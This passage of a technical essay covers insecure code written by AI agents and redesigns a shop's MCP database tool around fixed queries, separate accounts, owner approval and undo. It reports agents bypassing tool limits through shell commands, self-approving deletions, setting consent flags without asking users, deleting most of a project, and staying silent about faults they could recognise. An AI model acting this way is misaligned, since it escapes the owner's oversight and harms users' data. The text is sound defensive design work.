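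Stronger models show the same weakness. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and described only what the code had to do. Six leading models produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. The researchers chose difficult cases, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary AI-written code is insecure.

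In one task, the model had to import settings from a file in a format called YAML. Either of these lines does the job:

```java
new Yaml().load(text)                          // a hostile file can create unwanted objects
new Yaml(new SafeConstructor()).load(text)     // accepts only plain data
```

Kimi-K3 wrote the first, unsafe version and tested its program with 33 checks of its own. The program passed all 14 of the benchmark's functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version. As with Java's ECB mode, the unsafe call is the shorter one, and a safer default in the library would have protected Kimi-K3's program too.

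The models' success varied with the type of protection needed. Their code both worked and was secure in 34% of attempts when the risk was a memory error, which a careful programmer prevents with a check in the code at hand. This fell to about 2% when the program had to refuse to fetch certain addresses (the flaw in Markdownify), and to under 1% when it had to withhold private information. Nothing visible breaks without these protections, and the task description didn't mention them.

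#### Copying from nearby code

An agent that works on an existing project reads the code around its task and may imitate it. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, measured this with 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects. For each task, they removed a section of code where a memory fault had once occurred and asked an agent to write the missing code. They prepared two versions of the project that differed only in how secure similar code elsewhere was.

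All five models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code much less often in the insecure version. The share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower on average, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%. The effect was much smaller when the insecure code belonged to separate web applications that the agent had no need to read. In that experiment, the insecure applications lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 points.

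Lack of knowledge only partly explains why models write vulnerable code. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to review vulnerable code they had just written, the models identified the fault about 70% of the time. Without that request, Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the fault in only 12% of its final messages to the user, and GPT-6 Astra mentioned it in none. A separate review step could therefore catch many of these faults.

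The finding means that old code is more of a liability, because agents can copy the unsafe calls that developers leave in place after a deprecation notice.

#### Asking for secure code

Students and freelancers stored passwords securely much more often when researchers asked them to. The results for models are mixed.

| Study and model | Instruction | Working and secure without it | Working and secure with it |
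|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | One sentence asking for secure code | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, GLM-5.3 | Same | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Max | Same | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Same | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | A request for working and secure code | 86.7% | 87.9% |

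Sonnet 5.5 had less room to improve, because its tasks were evidently easier. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) also found that the instruction raised the share of secure programs from 87.1% to 91.2% but lowered the share that worked from 94.2% to 88.8%. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) supplied specific security requirements and found a similar trade-off. With those requirements, 86% of working programs resisted every attack, compared with 65% without a reminder. But the number that both worked and resisted every attack rose only from 17 to 18 of 28.

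In Wu and colleagues' tests, models given a general reminder still rarely withheld private data or refused dangerous addresses, the protections they most often missed. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code, it had more often planned and tested for the particular weakness involved. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that developers should name the risk, for example by asking for a function that rejects private network addresses. A vague warning may be enough to make a model refuse a suspicious request, but secure code requires the right check.

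Sun and colleagues found that instructions can also do harm. Asking agents to follow the project's existing style widened the gap between the secure and insecure projects to 39–55 points. Asking them to be careful or to follow security best practice narrowed it to 11–32 points, but didn't close it for any model.

#### Tests, linters and compile errors

Ordinary tests miss many of these faults. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran seven agent systems on 150 security tasks and examined 1,030 runs. In 170 of them (17%), the code passed the functional checks but had a security fault that the researchers confirmed by hand. The agent left out a necessary protection in 48% of these cases, introduced a new vulnerability in 31% and added an inadequate defence in 21%. One agent, asked to fix an unsafe shell command, limited the input's length but kept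 the command.

All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, so the 17% is weak evidence about current models. It could also be too low for the runs studied, because the researchers checked only code that a security linter or their own scoring program had flagged. Some of the systems had a second model as a reviewer, but it didn't stop the confirmed faults. The total excludes any faults the reviewer models caught, so it can't show how useful they were.

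Bai and colleagues ran the linter after the agents had finished. Sending the agent the linter's warnings while it can still change the code might work better, because each warning would identify a specific risk. SWE-agent's editing command did this for syntax errors. In Rashidi's study, models repaired 77% of the insecure code they were given, though some removed the bad pattern without adding the right protection. An agent could also silence the linter with a comment instead of fixing the code.

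Google's query interface would make it harder for an agent to write insecure code, because the agent would have to fix an unsafe query before its program compiled. The instructions and warnings in these studies made secure code more likely, but insecure code still ran.

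## A database tool redesigned step by step

A shop's agent can look up orders and delete duplicates without writing any SQL. If its tools run only fixed queries and the owner approves each deletion, she might answer three permission prompts a day instead of 200. The shop and its numbers are invented, and the evidence for each change comes from a different setting, so the example illustrates the earlier findings but doesn't test them.

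Customers of the candle shop sometimes press "Buy" twice, as Maya did with orders 1042 and 1043, and the owner asks the agent to remove the duplicate orders.

### One tool that runs any query

The first version has a single tool:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def run_sql(query: str) -> list:
    """Run a SQL query on the shop's database."""
    return db.execute(query)
```

The first line makes the function available to the model, and the text in triple quotes is its description. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) includes a very similar tool, `execute_sql`, as an example for an unrelated feature. The shop's version has no assurance level because it imposes no rule. To remove Maya's duplicate, the model might run `DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Maya' AND total = 38`, which deletes both copies and any earlier order she placed for the same amount.

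The quickest change is to add an instruction to the description:

```python
    """Run a SQL query on the shop's database.
    Never delete an order unless it is a duplicate."""
```

This rule exists only in the prompt. It is worth including because warnings in tool descriptions prevented most of the attacks in Shi and colleagues' experiment. But it wouldn't prevent the mistake with Maya's orders, where the model wrote the wrong condition while trying to delete a duplicate. Models can also ignore or lose instructions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 38 of them, the model ignored an instruction. In 28, the agent software had dropped the instruction while shortening a long session, so the model could not have followed it. Because people mostly report failures, these counts don't show how often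 models ignore instructions.

Next, the developer adds a confirmation input:

```python
def run_sql(query: str, confirm: bool = False) -> list:
    """Run a SQL query. Deletions need confirm=true."""
```

The program checks the flag, but the model sets it, so the requirement to get the owner's consent is still only an instruction in the prompt. In Yao and colleagues' tests, models often set such a flag without consulting the user. The researchers put in the same category a more elaborate version in which the tool returns a preview with a code and deletes the order once the model sends the code back. The model can read the code, so it can approve the deletion without asking the owner.

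### Fixed queries and separate accounts

The third change replaces `run_sql` with two narrow tools:

```python
QUERIES = {
    "orders":  "SELECT id, items, total, placed_at FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ?",
    "refunds": "SELECT id, order_id, amount FROM refunds WHERE customer_id = ?",
}

@mcp.tool()
def list_records(table: Literal["orders", "refunds"], customer_id: int) -> list:
    """List one customer's orders or refunds."""
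    return db.execute(QUERIES[table], (customer_id,)).fetchall()

@mcp.tool()
def delete_duplicate(order_id: int, keep_id: int) -> str:
    """Delete an order that repeats another one placed within ten minutes."""
    if not is_repeat(order_id, keep_id):
        return "Nothing deleted: the orders don't match."
    db.execute("DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = ?", (order_id,))
    return f"Deleted order {order_id}."
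```

The model chooses a table from a closed list, and the program looks up the matching query. The model can no longer write SQL, which makes that rule capability-bound. A similar restriction on developers has worked well at Google.

Code checks the rule that the agent may delete only duplicates, so a bug in `is_repeat` could break it. For instance, every order matches itself, so the function has to reject calls where both order numbers are the same. Even with a correct check, the agent could delete an order Maya wanted, because she may have meant to place two identical orders, one of them as a gift, and the database has no record of that.

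The fourth change limits the damage from faults in the tools' own code. In PostgreSQL, a common database, the developer can create two accounts with different permissions:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON orders, refunds TO shop_reader;
GRANT SELECT, DELETE ON orders TO shop_cleaner;
```

`list_records` connects as `shop_reader`, and only `delete_duplicate` connects as `shop_cleaner`. If a developer later adds a search tool that connects as `shop_reader` and carelessly joins the model's text into its query, the database still rejects any deletion. The reading tools are therefore capability-bound even when their code is wrong. Few of the agent programs that Weng and colleagues studied removed abilities in this way where they should have. The read-only account doesn't prevent a wrong call to `delete_duplicate` or stop a faulty search tool from revealing other customers' orders.

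### Approval outside the model

Only a person can settle whether Maya wanted both orders. The fifth change therefore makes the deletion tool show the owner a preview and wait for her answer. With MCP's Python SDK, it looks roughly like this:

```python
class Approval(BaseModel):
    delete: bool

async def ask_owner(order_id: int, keep_id: int) -> Approval | Elicit[Approval]:
    if not is_repeat(order_id, keep_id):
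        return Approval(delete=False)          # nothing to ask about
    return Elicit(f"Delete {summary(order_id)} and keep {summary(keep_id)}?", Approval)

@mcp.tool()
async def delete_duplicate(
    order_id: int, keep_id: int,
    approval: Annotated[Approval, Resolve(ask_owner)],
) -> str:
    """Delete an order that repeats another one, if the owner approves."""
    if not approval.delete:
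        return "Nothing deleted."
    cleaner.execute("DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = ?", (order_id,))
    return f"Deleted order {order_id}."
```

The owner might see the question "Delete order 1043 (Maya, 2 candles, $38, 14:07) and keep order 1042 (Maya, 2 candles, $38, 14:05)?" Unlike `confirm`, the `approval` input doesn't appear in the list of inputs the model receives. According to Model Context Protocol's *Dependencies*, the SDK ignores any value a host sends for such an input and uses only the result of the developer's function, here `ask_owner`.

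Under the July 2026 version of MCP, the question reaches the owner like this:

1. The model calls `delete_duplicate` with the numbers 1043 and 1042.
2. The server returns a question and an encrypted token instead of a result.
3. The host shows the question to the owner.
4. The host repeats the call with the same numbers, her answer and the token.
5. The server verifies the token, runs `ask_owner` again and deletes the order.

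The token ties the answer to that tool, those two numbers and the exact wording of the question, as Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains. The owner's approval for order 1043 therefore can't be used to delete order 1044. If somebody edits the order while she is deciding, the preview changes and the server asks her again. A preview that includes "last backup three minutes ago" would keep changing, so the server would repeat the question until the host gave up. Showing the backup's date and time instead would avoid this.

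The token doesn't guarantee that an approval works only once. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) leaves it to the server's developer to prevent reuse. A repeated approval can't delete the same order twice, but a refund tool could pay the same refund twice unless it recorded which approvals it had used.

The model cannot supply the approval, so that part is capability-bound. The rule that a person approved the deletion is only code-checked, because the server has to rely on the host's answer. The sample host code in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* accepts every question automatically, which the page recommends for tests. If a developer copied that code into a finished product, it would approve every deletion. The owner may also approve without reading, as most testers did in Anthropic's trial, though she will see far fewer prompts than they did.

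#### When nobody can answer

Many hosts can't show a server's question, and an agent that runs overnight may have nobody to ask. The sixth change is to refuse the deletion in both cases. The Python SDK already does this for the tool above. The call fails with an error if the host hasn't declared that it can display questions, and the deletion code never runs if the owner dismisses the question.

A developer could still undo this protection by making `ask_owner` return `Approval(delete=True)` when the host can't ask. This is plausible, because Yao and colleagues found that most tools that ask the user can run without an answer. According to the documentation for django-stateless-mcp, a third-party library, a tool that asks the user to correct a form can fall back on the values the model supplied, but a tool that asks before deleting a customer should do nothing without an answer.

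Code checks the refusal, and the remaining failure is unfinished work. For an overnight run, the agent's developer can save the approval request until morning. According to documentation from the internet company Cloudflare, a question sent through MCP typically waits minutes, while an approval stored in a long-running workflow can wait months or years.

### Prompts in an invented day

Suppose the agent makes 200 calls in a day, 197 to read orders and three to delete duplicates. The number of prompts depends on the tools and the host. All figures in this table are illustrative.

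| Design | Host prompts before every call | Host skips tools labelled read-only | Host never prompts, but shows servers' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| `run_sql`, with or without the instruction or `confirm` | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Separate tools, with or without separate accounts | 200 | 3 | 0 |
| Separate tools, and the server asks before deleting | 203 | 6 | 3 |

(On a host that neither prompts nor shows servers' questions, the last design causes no prompts and refuses all three deletions.)

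An owner who faced 200 prompts a day would probably add an allow rule for `run_sql`. That would stop the prompts, but it would also allow deletions, much as a rule for `python` allows any Python command. With separate tools, she can allow `list_records` and still see a prompt before each deletion.

The middle column depends on the tools' labels. A tool doesn't count as read-only by default, as a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains. If the developer forgets to label `list_records` as read-only, the owner gets 200 prompts again.

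The six prompts in the bottom row come in pairs because the server can't detect that the host has already prompted the owner. She could add an allow rule for `delete_duplicate`, since the server would still prompt her. That would leave three prompts, but it would be dangerous if a later version of the server stopped prompting.

### An escape hatch for free queries

The owner later wants to know which customers bought candles last December and never came back. Neither tool can retrieve that. If the agent has a shell and can find the database password, the model may write the query itself and run it from the command line. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which shell commands bypassed the limits on an agent's built-in tools. They also describe a user who switched off delete protection in the coding agent Cursor so it could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the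 project.

The shop's developer should therefore keep the password on the server, where the agent can't read it, and offer a supported way to run free queries:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def run_unreviewed_query(query: str, reason: str) -> list:
    """Run any read-only query on orders and refunds, for questions
    that list_records can't answer. The owner can read the log."""
    log(query, reason)
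    return reader.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Who controls the escape hatch depends on whether raw SQL is a separate tool or an optional `raw_sql` input to `list_records`. A developer might prefer the optional input because it takes fewer lines of code and gives the model one fewer tool to choose from.

| | Separate tool, off by default | `raw_sql` input on `list_records` |
|---|---|---|
| Who can switch it on | The owner | The model, by filling in the input |
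| Existing allow rule for `list_records` | Doesn't cover free queries | Covers free queries |
| How to count its use | Count calls to one tool | Inspect the inputs of every call |

Model Context Protocol (MCP) supports the first design by letting a server list different tools for callers with different permissions. The free-query tool can stay off the agent's list until the owner grants access. The list must not change as a side effect of another call, so the model can't turn the tool on by calling a different one. The ban on free queries is capability-bound while the tool is off and the server rejects calls to it.

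The plain name makes the tool easy to find in a log, as Rust's `unsafe` and Prisma's `$queryRawUnsafe` are easy to find in code. The name alone probably won't discourage use, since many websites include `unsafe-inline` in their security policies. The log also shows the developer which fixed queries are missing. If most of a month's free queries are about repeat customers, a fixed query for repeat customers would make those free queries unnecessary.

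A free-form query on the read-only account can't delete anything, but it could still bring customers' addresses into the model's conversation or run long enough to slow the checkout. The developer can limit the account to columns without personal details and set a time limit on queries. Free-form deletions are harder to contain, and the owner can run those herself in an ordinary database program.

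### Undo instead of approval

The owner wouldn't need to approve each deletion in advance if she could easily reverse it. Instead of erasing order 1043, the tool can record the time at which it hid the order:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET hidden_at = now() WHERE id = ?;              -- what the tool runs
GRANT SELECT, UPDATE (hidden_at) ON orders TO shop_cleaner;    -- replaces the DELETE permission
```

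The agent's account can now hide orders but not erase them, so permanent deletion is capability-bound. Each afternoon the owner reads one list of hidden orders and restores any mistakes. A separate job, which the agent can't run, erases hidden orders after 30 days.

Alternatively, the agent could stage deletions, which would take effect only when the owner accepts them. The choice matters if the shop packs orders during the day. If the agent wrongly hides an order, nobody packs it until the owner restores it. With staging, Maya gets her candles twice if the agent proposes the correct deletion but the owner doesn't look until evening. Hiding seems better here, provided the owner checks the list before the last parcels leave.

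Staged changes need the same care as the `confirm` flag. If a tool gives the model a batch number for the proposed deletions, and the model can also call a tool that accepts the batch, it can approve its own deletions. Only the owner's account should be able to accept a batch.

The best evidence for staging comes from files rather than databases. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user commits them, which the agent can't do itself. YoloFS also shows the agent what each command changed and lets it go back to an earlier state. They gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command, such as one that checks code style, also deleted or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks. With it, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were still uncommitted,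 so the user could reject them.

On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced prompts from 0.9 per task to 0.4, with almost the same success rate (99% and 98%). OpenAI's Codex, using a sandbox, also averaged 0.4 prompts. But the projects with hidden damage had at most 41 lines of code, and no real users reviewed the changes. In one of the three cases that Claude Code accepted, a script had replaced the project's settings with standard ones, and a hurried user might accept that change too.

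Undo also can't reverse effects outside the database. Restoring an order doesn't recall the cancellation email sent to Maya, and undo can't make a customer's leaked address secret again. Actions that have such effects still need approval in advance.

### Support in two SDKs

Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the software behind Claude Code, supports most of the design. By default, it denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has provided a way to approve it. For an overnight run, she can allow `list_records` and choose the mode `dontAsk`, which denies any call that would otherwise prompt for approval. For daytime runs, she can write a function that shows the owner each approval request.

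If she puts `delete_duplicate` on the list of allowed tools, the SDK approves the call before it reaches her function, so any check she wrote there never runs. In the TypeScript version, a tool set to `always_ask` can also run without asking the user, because some modes approve it first. Anthropic documents a stricter option, in which an MCP server labels a tool as needing user interaction. Calls to that tool go to her function even if an allow rule covers it, and `dontAsk` mode refuses them.

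If a developer marks the deletion tool `needs_approval` in OpenAI's Agents SDK, she can save the paused run and resume it later, so a deletion requested at midnight can wait until morning. OpenAI advises developers to refuse the action if the review times out. Its sample code displays only the tool's name, so the developer has to add the preview. Without it, an owner would see that the agent wants to cancel an order but not which one.

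The release of the OpenAI SDK that Yao and colleagues examined couldn't show a question from an MCP server. With that release, the MCP version of `delete_duplicate` would refuse every deletion, even one the owner had approved through the SDK. The developer could solve this by moving the tool out of the MCP server and into the agent program, where `needs_approval` can protect it.

### Costs

The fixed queries reduce flexibility. Each new kind of question needs either a new tool or the escape hatch, and a change to the database's columns may break several queries at once.

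Approval also slows down every deletion, which needs a second request and an answer from the owner. Under the Python SDK's default, she has ten minutes to answer before the agent has to start the call again. She can't approve a question sent before a server restart unless the developer has set up a permanent key for the tokens. A shop that runs several copies of the server needs the same key on all of them, because her answer may reach a different copy from the one that sent the question.

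Recoverable deletion requires changes in the rest of the shop's software. Every sales report has to leave out hidden orders, or it will count Maya's candles twice. `is_repeat` has to ignore them too. Otherwise the agent could hide order 1043 because it repeats 1042, then hide 1042 because it repeats 1043.

MCP is still changing. The July 2026 version dropped the earlier method of asking a question mid-call, so developers who used that method directly have to rewrite their tools for newer hosts. The form used in `delete_duplicate` works with both older and newer hosts.

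With only three deletions a day, the owner may not need a deletion tool. The agent could list suspected duplicates, and she could delete them in the shop's own order page. That would take her a few more clicks, but the developer wouldn't have to maintain approval code or a second account, and the agent would need only read permission.
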